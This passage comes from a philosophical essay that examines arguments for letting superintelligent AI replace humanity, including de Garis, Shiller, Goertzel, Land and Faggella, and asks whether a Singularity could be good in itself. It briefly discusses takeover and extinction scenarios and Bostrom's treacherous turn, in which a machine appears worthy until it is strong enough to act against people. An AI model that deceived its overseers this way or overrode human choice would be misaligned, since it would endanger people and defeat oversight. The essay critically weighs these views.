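| Minds in permanent bliss that learn nothing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Contented artificial people who continue human culture on Earth and never change | Yes | No | Yes | No |
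| Miserable geniuses with no trace of human culture who explore the galaxy | No | Yes | No | Only if joy is unnecessary |

### De Garis and the artilects

De Garis has led projects to build artificial brains in Japan, Belgium and China. He calls the machines he envisions "artilects", short for artificial intellects. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, De Garis (1990) imagined a worldwide ban on them and asked whether it should be permanent. He suggested that perhaps humanity had a duty to begin the next major phase of evolution and that refusing would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale.

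De Garis later set out the arguments on both sides in *The Artilect War*. He calls the supporters of artilects Cosmists and their opponents Terrans. Cosmists point out that people live about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars. They argue that artilects could travel through this universe and understand it, and that ordinary human concerns look pathetic by comparison. Cosmists who have given up traditional religion could also get a sense of awe and purpose from the project, since they would feel they were building gods. De Garis adds that people are curious by nature, and that companies and armies will compete to build ever more intelligent machines. These last two points may be reasons to expect artilects, but they are not reasons to want them.

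Terrans reply that artilects might come to see people as pests, and could easily exterminate them. Engineers would probably use evolutionary methods to build artilects, so nobody could predict how such complex machines would behave. Terrans would also be horrified to see their children turn into something alien, and would call Cosmists selfish for risking everyone's lives as well as their own. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. Terrans would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect.

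De Garis expects this dispute to end in a war that kills billions of people, because the Terrans would have to attack before the artilects existed and the Cosmists would prepare for the attack. He once considered sending the Cosmists to build their machines on a distant planet, but thought some Terrans would fear the artilects' return. When he asks his lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the danger, between 40% and 60% usually vote yes. People who attend such lectures are not typical, but the votes show that many others share his sympathy for the Cosmists. He counts himself in both camps. In 2001 he thought work on artificial brains should continue for another thirty years or so because it would be so useful, but he wanted to warn people while they could still stop the artilects.

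He valued a single artilect at "a trillion, trillion, trillion human beings", or 10³⁶. He calculates the same ratio between the processing speeds of an asteroid-sized artilect (10⁵² bits a second) and a human brain (10¹⁶). If he based the valuation on speed, it has a consequence that nobody would accept. The largest AI data centres already perform well over 10²⁰ operations a second, so by the same measure each would be worth more than 10,000 people.

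De Garis's 1990 essay also gives a reason to doubt that artilects would stay valuable. He expected them to experiment on their own structure. A mind that rewrites its highest goals has no higher goal by which to judge the result, so survival might be the only test left. He concluded that the artilects could lose their sympathy for people. By the same reasoning, they could lose their curiosity, or anything else that a Cosmist admires in them.

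### A destiny for the universe

Other writers are more confident about where evolution is going. In *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, Dorobantu (2021) examines what he calls the "midwife proposal", the idea that humanity's role in the universe is to bring forth superintelligence. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines. Their intelligence would then spread from Earth and reorganise matter and energy into the best possible computers. He calls this the "ultimate destiny" of the universe.

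James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that the Earth regulates itself like a living organism, expected people to fall behind instead. In *Novacene* (2019) he predicted electronic beings that would think roughly 10,000 times as fast as we do. He thought they would keep us because living things help cool the planet as the sun slowly gets hotter. Dorobantu finds this far too optimistic. The danger from the sun is hundreds of millions of years away, and superintelligent machines might invent a better way to cool the Earth. They could also keep every species except ours, which has done more than any other to warm the planet.

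The economist Ted Chu (2014), in *What Is the Singularity?*, argues that maximising human happiness is unattainable and runs against the "will" of the universe, in which our species has only a transitory role. Chu wants people to make a posthuman future their mission. But he has little enthusiasm for the Singularity itself, because the usual definitions are neutral and give people nothing to aim for. He also rejects Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish. He suggests that if people can explain nuclear power to hunter-gatherers, advanced successors should be able to find metaphors to explain their world to us.

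The theologian Dorobantu raises several objections to this way of thinking. If the universe favours intelligence, it should already contain many civilisations older than ours, and some should have begun to fill it with machines. Astronomers have seen no sign of them. Kurzweil and Lovelock both answer that we are the first, which Dorobantu considers wildly improbable. He thinks it more likely that intelligent life almost never arises, but in that case the universe can hardly be striving to produce it.

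This objection is weaker than it looks, because machines that filled the galaxy would leave few places where a civilisation like ours could arise later. Anyone who wonders why the galaxy is silent is therefore likely to belong to an early civilisation. But even if Kurzweil and Lovelock are right that we are the first, this would not show that the universe has a purpose.

Dorobantu also asks what purpose saturating the universe with intelligence would serve, and what would happen once it was complete. He answers that the universe has already awakened in human beings, who can enter into a relationship with God, so it needs no further stage. Few people outside his faith will accept this, but his question is fair. A tendency in nature doesn't give anyone a duty to assist it. Disorder in the universe tends to increase, for example, but nobody thinks we should help to increase it.

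Dorobantu is most worried about what the midwife proposal would do to ethics. If spreading intelligence is the purpose of everything, people might judge a human life by its contribution to that purpose and condemn anyone who refuses to merge with a machine. Neither Kurzweil nor Lovelock proposes this, but Dorobantu thinks it follows from what they say.

The proposal depends on a prediction that its supporters seldom state, that successors will spread, remain intelligent and be conscious. A universe full of intelligent machines that felt nothing would not have awakened in any sense that matters to Kurzweil or Lovelock. As Dorobantu says, nobody knows whether a machine can be conscious.

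### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, states the assumption about consciousness openly, and his argument needs no cosmic purpose. It depends only on how well future lives go. Its steps are roughly these:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
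2. They will be able to leave out ageing, cruelty, unfulfillable desires and other human troubles, so these minds could have much better lives than ours.
3. Land, energy and effort are limited, and would produce more well-being if they supported artificial minds instead of humans.
4. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
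5. Humanity could die out gradually at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
6. So people should arrange for humanity to die out and leave its resources to artificial minds.

Shiller proposes that each generation have fewer children than the last, without anyone using force or committing suicide. The final humans would have one another and their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether it would be wrong to decline, and claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing".

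He defends step 4 by starting from a duty not to harm. Suppose people enrich themselves with a policy that ruins the climate. The policy also affects who is born, so those who suffer from it a century later would never have existed without it. They can't complain that it made them worse off, yet most people think the policy is wrong. Shiller argues that anyone who agrees should also accept a duty to benefit future generations. When each policy leads to different people being born, the choice harms or helps nobody in particular. The climate policy must then be wrong because it leads to a worse-off population when a better-off one was available, and refusing to make a small sacrifice for a better future does the same.

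His second argument is that most policies have both good and bad effects in the distant future, so nearly every policy would be wrong if only the bad ones counted. This is true, but good effects can make up for bad ones without creating a duty. A couple may think it is permissible to have a child because the child's probable happiness outweighs the ordinary pains of life, without thinking that they ought to have one.

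Shiller also answers three objections to the conclusion. The first is that struggle and imperfection enrich human lives. He replies that designers could give artificial minds whatever imperfections were good for them, even mortality or bad luck in love, and that humans are very unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery already. The second is that people could improve themselves instead. He thinks that building a new kind of mind will be easier than repairing bodies that did not evolve to be easily repaired, and that humans would still need food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial minds could be more varied than humans, and could keep a few small human communities if diversity required it.

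AI has advanced much faster than medicine since he wrote, which seems to support his reply about improving people. But engineers have mostly made machines more capable, and it is unclear whether this has brought anyone closer to creating a mind with a good life.

If Shiller is right, replacing humans with artificial minds could greatly increase total well-being. Suppose that an artificial life is five times as good as a human one and uses a tenth of the resources. The resources that support 10 billion people would then support 100 billion artificial minds, with fifty times as much well-being in total. Someone who cared only about the expected total would prefer replacement even if the new minds had only a 3 per cent chance of being conscious, since the expected total would be 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 times the human one.

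Most people would find this reckless, and even someone who accepts Shiller's premises has a good reason to wait. Humanity could still make way for artificial minds in two hundred years if it became clear that they were conscious and happy. If people died out first and the machines turned out to feel nothing, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Shiller calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether artificial minds exist. He replies that this doubt does not affect the moral question, because better theories of consciousness might remove it, but until they do, the doubt is a reason not to act on his conclusion.

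### How uncertain is the successors' welfare?

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a February and March 2025 survey of 67 people about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

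| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% likely |
| Will one exist by 2030? | 20% likely |
| Will one exist by 2050? | 50% likely |
| Will one exist by 2100? | 65% likely |
| What share of digital minds will humans have created on purpose? | 37% |
| What share of their welfare will belong to minds with over 1,000 times the human capacity for it? | 7.5% |
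| Could a computer have welfare without any subjective experience? | 10% likely |

The questions about shares concerned the situation ten years after the first digital mind, and assumed that this mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. Given this assumption, the median respondent expected digital minds to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one. Respondents were much less sure whether that welfare would be good or bad. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly positive), the median answer was 5 and the mean 4.4. A fifth of those who answered expected more bad than good.

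Optimistic respondents thought designers might build happy minds deliberately, perhaps because happy minds would work better, and that digital minds might be able to alter themselves to avoid suffering. Pessimists thought companies would design systems to be useful and give little attention to how they felt. They also thought that training might be painful, that the work might be monotonous, and that owners might not believe their machines could suffer. Shiller imagines designers who set out to create excellent lives, but many respondents thought that few or no digital minds would result from a deliberate decision, while others expected nearly all of them to. So someone who makes the welfare argument has to predict who will build the successors and why, as well as what kinds of mind are possible.

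If bad lives are as likely as good ones, a larger population of digital minds adds nothing to the expected total. In the earlier example, suppose that the new minds have an even chance of being conscious, and that if they are, their lives could be either as good as Shiller hopes or equally bad. Replacement then increases expected well-being only if a conscious mind is more than 52 per cent likely to have a good life. The survey gives little reason to be confident that the probability is that high, though it does not show that it is lower.

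Opinions on machine consciousness also differ widely. Hutter believes that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. Dorobantu thinks AI has so far made no progress towards consciousness, however well it imitates intelligence. Asking the machines may not settle the matter. Respondents to the survey expected a minority of unconscious systems to claim to have experiences, and a minority of digital minds to falsely deny having them.

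A few philosophers think a being could have welfare without any experience, for example because it has goals that can succeed or fail. If they are right, even unconscious successors could have good lives. Most of the respondents doubted this view, though Caviola and Saad point out that the respondents hardly engaged with the published arguments for it.

Even conscious and happy successors might not treat one another well. Hutter predicts that people would value a virtual life less because copying it would be cheap. He compares this to printing, which lowered the price of knowledge that had once existed only in manuscripts. Someone with a backup from yesterday could join a lethal sport and lose no more than a day. Hutter thinks that societies might come to accept freezing, altering or even killing digital minds, as people now do with software.

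He is describing how much people would care about a virtual life, which may differ from how much it matters. A tortured copy suffers as much as a tortured original would. But his prediction weakens any argument that relies on large numbers of happy successors, because the easy copying that makes those numbers possible might also lead others to treat each one as disposable. Identical copies pose a further problem, because philosophers disagree about whether a thousand of them having exactly the same pleasant afternoon would count as a thousand good afternoons or one.

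### The people who would lose out

In Shiller's scenario humans die of old age, but after a Singularity, successors might kill the people then alive. The successors' happiness would not compensate the victims, because compensation has to reach the person who suffered the loss. If a thief steals one person's savings and gives twice as much to a stranger, the victim is no better off. Someone who cares only about total welfare can still say that the outcome is better, but most people think that there are things nobody may do to one person for the sake of another, and that killing someone to make room is among the most serious.

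The same reasoning would apply to the successors. Once they could design even better minds, they would have as much reason to make way as we did, and so would the minds after them. Shiller might welcome this, as long as each generation was replaced gently. But the principle gives any particular kind of successor no more security than it gives us, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that one kind will enjoy the universe for billions of years.

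Even a gentle extinction might harm living people more than step 5 allows. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what people do matters to them only because they expect others to live after them. A scientist looking for a cure, or a parent passing on a family business, might lose motivation if the next generation were to be the last. Artificial heirs might be able to use the cure's underlying science or run the business. How much this would comfort people depends on whether they could think of artificial minds as heirs.

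### Strangers or descendants?

Shiller compares attachment to humanity with prejudice in favour of one's own sex or race. Bernard Williams rejected this comparison in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and thought that a human who agreed to help the aliens would have forgotten whose side they were on. He argued that a preference for human beings needs no justification from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view.

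In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that an artificial being with no morally relevant difference from a human would deserve similar consideration, and that we would probably have extra duties to it if we had created it. This is a strong argument against mistreating such beings, but it doesn't follow that we must create them or hand the planet over to them. Parents owe their child a great deal, but a couple has no duty to have one. Similarly, a family may keep its house even if a larger and happier family would make better use of it.

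Partiality may permit people to continue their own species, but it wouldn't permit them to torture conscious machines for entertainment. It also depends on who counts as one's own kind, and some writers think AI does. Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AIs are literally our descendants. Evolution by natural selection, in its general form, needs only things that cause similar things to exist later, whether through DNA, culture or some other means. A novel that inspires similar novels has descendants in this sense, though they can't reproduce without people. So does a kicked pebble that knocks other pebbles in the same direction, though those pebbles soon come to rest.

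Hanson adds that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them and indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. He thinks we should be indulgent towards future AIs. He argues that descendants most deserve indulgence when they inherit many of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread. AIs already take in most of human culture, and he expects them to take in more.

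One reader replied that calling AIs "descendants" stretches the biologist's term and doesn't explain why anyone should care about them. People love their children partly from instinct and partly because they raised them, and neither reason automatically extends to a machine. Hanson's evolutionary theory may explain why parents are indulgent, but it doesn't show that they ought to be. His own conditions also exclude the outcome people most fear, since an AI that exterminated our human grandchildren would have greatly harmed our other descendants.

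Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, treats the matter more as a choice of attitude. He expects AI to succeed humanity in any case, and has said that people can regard the new minds as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. He is partly right, since adoptive parents do come to regard a stranger's child as their own. But they usually meet the child first, and we don't yet know what the successors would be like. Whether pride would be appropriate depends on that, including on whether they would kill people.

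The argument from descent therefore depends on how much the successors would inherit from us and keep. A system trained on human writing starts with a great deal of our culture, but it might redesign itself many times. If each redesign preserved 99 per cent of what remained, 37 per cent would be left after a hundred redesigns and less than 1 per cent after five hundred. Human cultures also change, and few people today share many beliefs with their ancestors of ten thousand years ago. But those ancestors would have recognised our grief at a funeral, and a much altered machine might have nothing like it.

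### Growth, with or without us

Some people admire successors for what they could become. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) starts from the idea that the future should contain as much happiness as possible. He worries that this could lead to a "universal orgasm", a single wave of joy in which intelligence and life no longer exist. He therefore values growth too, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe.

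Goertzel admits that humans are far from maximally happy, and that a universe run on joy and growth alone would probably not keep us. It might painlessly destroy any mind that was too unhappy or unproductive and replace it with a better one. So he adds a third value, choice: beings should be free to decide their own future, even if they choose unhappiness or stagnation.

This protects people less than it seems to. Goertzel wants to balance the three values against one another, and when two beings' choices conflict, he would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth. That would usually be a superintelligence. Suppose it could produce 1,000 units of joy and growth from the matter people are made of, while people would produce 10, and overriding their choice would count as a loss of 100. Overriding it would still give a total of 900, against 10 for leaving people alone.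 Goertzel considered giving choice absolute priority wherever wills do not conflict, but disliked the idea because everyone might then retreat into private video games for ever.

In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) again recommends joy, growth and freedom for all beings. But he admits that sufficiently advanced minds may find his philosophy as silly as every other human one, and says this would not sadden him. His view leaves people in an awkward position, because their safety would depend on successors who respect choice, and the growth that makes those successors admirable might also lead them to abandon that respect.

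Daniel Faggella, who writes about AI and interviews researchers, tries to say in advance what would make growth worth the losses. He calls an intelligence a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and so morally valuable that a person would gladly let it determine the future of life in place of humanity. It would have to be conscious and keep expanding its powers and exploring what is possible. Faggella does not think racing to build the most powerful machine is a good way to get a worthy successor, and he wants countries to coordinate first.

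It is hard to tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one before handing over control. People can observe a machine's capabilities, at least while these are not far beyond their own, but they have no agreed test for consciousness. A machine could also seem worthy until it is strong enough to act against people, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Even a machine that passed every test at first might later lose the qualities that made it worthy. To rely on its growth, people would have to foresee a direction of change that lasts through many stages they can't understand.

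### Nick Land and intelligence without human values

The British philosopher Nick Land rejects the requirement that successors be worthy by any human standard. In the 1990s he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He describes capitalism as a process that already behaves like an artificial intelligence, using people to build its own machinery. He does not promise that what emerges will be happy or conscious, or that it will remember us fondly.

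Land also attacks the orthogonality thesis in his essay *Against Orthogonality*. Bostrom treats self-improvement as a means to almost any final goal. Land argues that if every powerful mind therefore has to pursue intelligence, a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete one that diverts it to something else, such as making paperclips or looking after humans. On this view, binding a superintelligence to human welfare would only handicap it, and something less constrained would eventually replace it.

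Land's claim about competition is doubtful. A mind that wants paperclips can also invest in its own intelligence for as long as this helps, and make the paperclips later. And if one superintelligence gained control early and prevented rivals from arising, it could spend its resources however it liked. His argument requires the competition to continue forever, which is a prediction about a world that nobody understands.

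Even if Land is right about who would win, that isn't a reason to support the winner. Bacteria may well outlast humanity, but nobody concludes that we should make way for them. The other defenders of successors appeal to something many people already value, such as happiness, family or discovery. Land does not, so evidence that successors would be miserable or cruel would not count against his view. But someone who holds those values can also accept his whole forecast and still try to prevent it.

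## Whether a Singularity could be good apart from its outcomes

Land admires growing intelligence whether or not anybody benefits from it. Many people have a milder feeling that a Singularity would be magnificent whatever came of it. To test this feeling, we have to set aside every later benefit and harm, from cures and works of art to extinction, and ask whether anything of value is left.

If a Singularity had value apart from its outcomes, that value would be final, meaning that the Singularity would be good for its own sake. The value would not be intrinsic, because it would depend partly on who made the superhuman minds and what came before them.

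### Event, process and state

The process is the work that leads to a Singularity, the event is the transition itself, and the state is the world that exists afterwards. They differ much as an engagement, a wedding and a marriage do. A guest who calls a wedding wonderful because the couple were happy for the next fifty years is praising the marriage.

Defenders of a Singularity often value what it would lead to. De Garis values one artilect as much as a trillion trillion trillion people, but nearly all of an artilect's existence would come after the event. Kurzweil's awakened universe is also a state that the event would bring about. If these outcomes would be good, the Singularity has instrumental value, and any other route to them would do as well.

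### Two tests

Imagine two histories that end in exactly the same world. In one, a superintelligence appears in 2040 and builds that world within a few years. In the other, people take ten thousand years to build it, improving their tools and their own minds so gradually that each generation understands and controls what it is doing. Nobody is worse off because of the wait. Is anything missing from the slow history?

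Let *W* be the value of the final world, *f* the value of the fast route and *s* the value of the slow one. If these values simply add up, the difference between the histories is

(*W* + *f*) − (*W* + *s*) = *f* − *s*.

If the fast and slow histories lead to the same final world, the value of that world, however great, is no reason to prefer either one. A defender of the Singularity has to explain why the fast route itself is better. The slow history lacks the single feat of making a mind that far surpasses its makers, but it contains a great many smaller feats, all performed by people.

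For the second test, imagine that an unpreventable physical disaster destroys everything at noon. In one history, a laboratory completes the first superintelligence a minute before noon, while in the other it would have finished a minute after. Was anything gained in the first history? The disaster occurs in both because otherwise the comparison would be about whether a Singularity is worth the end of the world.

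A similar pair is two mountaineers who die in the same avalanche, one having just reached the summit and the other a minute away from it. Many people feel that the first climber's life contained something that the second's lacked. Part of this is her minute of joy, so suppose thick fog kept her from knowing she had arrived. Some people, but not all, will still feel a difference. Likewise, the researchers in the thought experiment must never learn that their machine worked. The machine must also have no time to think, because any knowledge it gained could have final value of its own.

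The two tests can give different answers, and each combination suggests a different kind of value.

| Is anything missing from the slow history? | Is anything gained just before the end? | Value of the Singularity apart from its results |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It has a value that slow progress cannot supply |
| No | Yes | It has a value, but slow progress supplies as much |
| Yes | No | It has value only as part of a longer history |
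| No | No | None |

### A difficult achievement

The best reason to think that something is gained just before the end comes from work on achievement. The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. Climbing Mount Everest is an achievement, but reaching the top by helicopter is not. Tying shoelaces is not an achievement for most people, but it may be one for a man with one arm.

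An achievement need not produce anything valuable. Nobody gains much from being on top of a mountain, yet the first ascent of Everest was a great achievement. Bradford argues in *The Value of Achievements* (2012) that even a valuable product, such as a cure for cancer, accounts for only part of an achievement's value, and that the rest comes from the difficulty of the task. According to *The intrinsic value of achievements* (2017), she thinks this value increases as the task gets harder.

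Bradford uses a form of perfectionism to explain why difficulty could be good, even though people usually try to avoid it. Perfectionism is the theory that a good life consists in exercising the capacities most characteristic of human beings. Reason is one of these, and she argues that the will is another. People use their will most when something is hard, and they use reason to do it competently. She points out that people bake bread and take up carpentry in their free time, though they could easily buy something better.

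Building a superintelligence has been very hard, and many thousands of people have worked towards it for decades. On Bradford's account, finishing it could be a great achievement even if everything ended a minute later. The event matters as well as the process, because hard work without a product would not be an achievement.

This gives no reason to prefer the Singularity in the first test. Ten thousand years of slow progress would involve at least as much difficulty, and people would do all the work themselves. Someone who values achievement for Bradford's reasons should probably prefer the slow history.

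Her requirement of competence is harder to meet. People can achieve something partly by luck, as in the discovery of penicillin, but not if they are badly confused about what they are doing. Engineers train today's AI systems on enormous amounts of data and often cannot explain how the systems work. A laboratory that enlarged its latest model and was surprised to find it had made a superintelligence would be like a farmer who strikes oil while digging a well. If the researchers had meant to build a machine that people could control, and people could not control it, they would have failed. But they would not be incompetent merely because the machine surpassed them. A programmer whose chess program always beats her has succeeded, even if she can't follow its play.

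*Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that Bradford's theory is too narrow because it concentrates on the will. On the revised theory, an achievement can fully exercise any of a range of human capacities. A poet who effortlessly writes a perfect poem in ten minutes might then have achieved something, and so might a researcher who caused a Singularity with one brilliant idea.

Either way, the achievement would have to be worth a great deal to justify the risk. Bradford accepts that other duties often matter more than achievement, which is partly why valuing achievement doesn't oblige anyone to wash clothes by hand. If a good Singularity worth 100 and extinction worth −1,000 were equally likely, the achievement alone would have to be worth more than 450, or four and a half times all the benefits of success.

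### Whose achievement would it be?

When machines do most of the work, people may deserve little credit for the result. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) assess achievements by four things: the value of the product, the person's causal contribution, how much they sacrificed for it and how voluntary their commitment was. They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three for human workers.

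One of their examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its designers built it, but it developed strategies that surprised them, so they were not responsible for its particular winning moves. They also avoided the hard work of finding those moves.

In an intelligence explosion, people would design only the first machine, and each machine would design the next. If the first was about as capable as a human researcher and only the tenth was far beyond one, people would have built a machine that was not yet a Singularity. They could be proud of what followed, as a teacher can be when her pupil's pupil wins a Nobel Prize, but the Singularity would not be their own achievement.

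How much credit people deserve also depends on their role. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish workers who direct machines from those who maintain machines and those who take orders from them. They compare the maintenance workers to a touring musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but not part of the performance. Researchers who set an AI's goals and check its results could claim a good share of the credit for a Singularity, and much more than technicians who keep the data centre running while the AI decides what to try next. If Anthropic's figures are right, the share of its research that people lead is already shrinking.

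Humanity as a whole would not deserve credit for building a superintelligence just because AI systems learn from text that huge numbers of people wrote. Most of those people had no idea that they were contributing, and some would have refused, so they were not building a superintelligence competently or voluntarily.

Machines could earn most of the credit for a Singularity under the rule proposed in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which bases scientific credit on causal intellectual contribution. The paper also proposes that researchers keep records of prompts, hypotheses and human interventions so that others can tell who contributed what. But machines could deserve this credit without having achieved anything in Bradford's sense. In her theory, the value comes from exercising the will against difficulty, so a machine that had no will, or for which the work was easy, would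 not produce that value.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that if outcomes matter, it matters little who wrote the prompt. A patient, for example, does not care who discovered a cure. The paper leaves open whether inquiry is also valuable in itself. In the second test there are no outcomes, so almost the only thing that can matter is who did the work. A Singularity brought about by machines would therefore have very little value in itself for people.

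Danaher and Nyholm also doubt that anyone can achieve something bad. They reject a theory that says a serial killer who meets his target has achieved something, just as Einstein did. If they are right, people would have to know how a Singularity turned out before they could call it an achievement. The second test avoids this problem because the disaster had another cause. But if a laboratory's work caused human extinction, on their view the difficulty of that work would not make it an achievement.

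### Part of a larger whole

Moore's principle that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts suggests another kind of value. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, introduces the principle by asking how the value of a life relates to the value of its days. The simplest answer is to add up the days. By that measure, a life with three stages worth 2, 5 and 8 is exactly as good as one with the same stages in reverse, since both total 15, yet many people would rather have the life that improves.

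Someone might think of the history of life on Earth in this way. Single cells led to animals, animals led to people, and people might lead to minds greater than their own. A Singularity could improve this history even if it were worth nothing by itself, as a final chord can complete a piece of music though nobody would want to hear it alone. The value *W* of the final world would then no longer simply cancel out in the first test, because the same world might complete one history better than another.

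Moore's principle does not determine which history is better. Slow progress in which people understood every step could form a better whole than progress in which they handed the work to machines. Moore also thought that a bad thing and an indifferent thing could form a whole much worse than the bad thing alone. A species that spent its last century racing to build its own replacement and finished one minute before the end might seem more foolish than magnificent.

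*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle, because a sceptic can often explain the examples without it. A person whose life improves has hope in the early stages and satisfaction in the later ones, so perhaps the stages are really worth 3, 6 and 9, and the ordinary sum is enough. A similar explanation for the history of life would need somebody to feel that hope and satisfaction, but those feelings are benefits, which we have excluded.

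### Is intelligence only a means?

If intelligence is only skill at reaching goals, as Bostrom uses the word, then someone who celebrates its growth without caring what it is for is like a miser who loves money but never spends it.

A defender can reply that people often come to value a means as an end. Korsgaard's cook prizes an enamelled frying pan for its own sake, and perfectionists think that reasoning well is part of a good life. But the cook's pan has to be useful for frying, and perfectionists value the exercise of reason. The superintelligence in the second test never has time to think. If its intelligence is valuable as an end, it would have that value only when used, so the value belongs to the state that follows the Singularity.

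People may also overrate intelligence because it is what they are good at. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, suggests that a cheetah that could think about evolution would probably consider speed the most valuable trait. He argues that nobody has shown that general intelligence, the ability to solve many kinds of problems, is a good strategy for long-term survival.

Klotz first points to how long other forms of life have lasted. Horseshoe crabs have changed little in more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Single-celled cyanobacteria have lasted for at least 2.7 billion years. Large brains can help an individual survive and still endanger its species. Klotz cites one study in which larger-brained birds were less likely to die, but another in which larger-brained mammals were at greater risk of extinction because they have longer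 pregnancies and fewer young.

He also treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. When an asteroid impact wiped out about three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food and to live in burrows or water. Mammals later evolved larger brains as they filled the niches the dinosaurs had left.

Klotz is most troubled that general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that makes a species dangerous to itself. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks the danger comes from general intelligence itself, because the ability to change the world grows faster than the ability to predict the results. If so, even an AI that shared human values could cause a catastrophe.

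The evidence has serious limits, several of which Klotz acknowledges. We notice the simple forms of life that survived and forget the many that died out. People can also pass on knowledge of a danger through culture, and artificial minds may differ greatly from biological ones. The comparison to horseshoe crabs is also flawed because they are a group of species, none of which has lasted 450 million years. An ordinary species may survive for only a few million years, so *Homo sapiens* is too young to count as a success or a failure.

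The great extinctions are weak natural experiments too, because no species with general intelligence was alive during any of them. Klotz admits that a sufficiently advanced species might deflect an asteroid. Cyanobacteria may also be an exception to his claim about self-made danger. They released oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life at the time and may have helped to freeze the planet.

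Survival is an outcome, so the paper does not settle whether intelligence is valuable for its own sake. Klotz partly accepts that understanding and beauty may be good no matter how long a species lasts. His evidence is more useful against the common argument that more intelligence must be better because people have accomplished so much.

### Good for whom, and good as what?

Moore assumed that a thing can be simply good. The philosopher Peter Geach argued against this in *Good and Evil* (1956) by comparing a red car with a good car. If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. But nobody can find out that something is a good car by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car. Geach concluded that a thing can only be good or bad as a thing of some kind.

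Geach applied this to events, using the murder of Julius Caesar as an example. The murder harmed Caesar as a living creature, but it was a fitting end for a man who hoped that people would worship him, and his killers may have acted well or badly. Geach thought it senseless, however, to ask whether the murder itself was a good or bad event. If he was right, it is equally senseless to ask whether a Singularity would be a good or bad event. People can tell a good car from a bad one because they know what a car is for, but a Singularity has no such purpose.

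Judith Jarvis Thomson later defended a similar view. Almotahari and Hosein (2014) explain in *Is anything just plain good?* that she and Geach both used it to reject consequentialism, because consequentialists need to call some outcomes simply better than others. Critics have made two main replies. One is that Geach's examples show how people normally use "good", but not that calling something good without specifying a kind makes no sense. The other is that even if the English word does not express plain goodness, people can still discuss plain goodness.

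These replies are reasonable, but they only leave open the possibility that a Singularity would be simply good. Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, points out that Geach was attacking Moore's use of "good" in particular, and Moore's principle about wholes would be hard to state without that use. Bradford's argument is safer because she is describing what makes a person's life go well, so she can say that building a superintelligence would be good *for* its builders. That is a poor justification for them to offer anyone else, since billions of other people would share the danger without having achieved anything.

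### Motives and arguments

Some critics dispute a step in the argument by saying that intelligence is only a means, or that nothing is simply good. Others try to explain why people find the argument attractive.

The religious scholar Robert Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces hopes for a Singularity to ancient Jewish and Christian movements. Their members expected God to defeat evil soon and found a new kingdom, where good people would live forever in glorified bodies. Geraci finds the same pattern in the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, though these writers mostly reject the God of those movements. In their version, technological evolution will soon free people from the limits of the body. People will copy their minds into machines, live forever in virtual worlds and even recreate the dead.

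Geraci says these hopes matter whether or not the predictions come true, because they already influence public debate and research funding. Other cultures view machines differently. In Japan, where Shinto holds that natural and manufactured objects can be sacred, priests performed rituals when factories introduced some of the first industrial robots.

None of this refutes a calculation about lifespans, which anyone can check regardless of who hopes it is right. It is more damaging to the claim that a Singularity would be good in itself, because the main evidence for that claim is how people react to imaginary cases. People who grew up with stories in which history has a climax may feel that a Singularity would be momentous because of those stories. The climax mattered in them because God intended it, so people who leave God out may still have the feeling without the reason for it. Researchers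 could investigate this by giving the two tests to people from traditions that have no such story. If those people thought that nothing was missing from the slow history, the feeling would seem more likely to come from the stories than from an insight into what is good.

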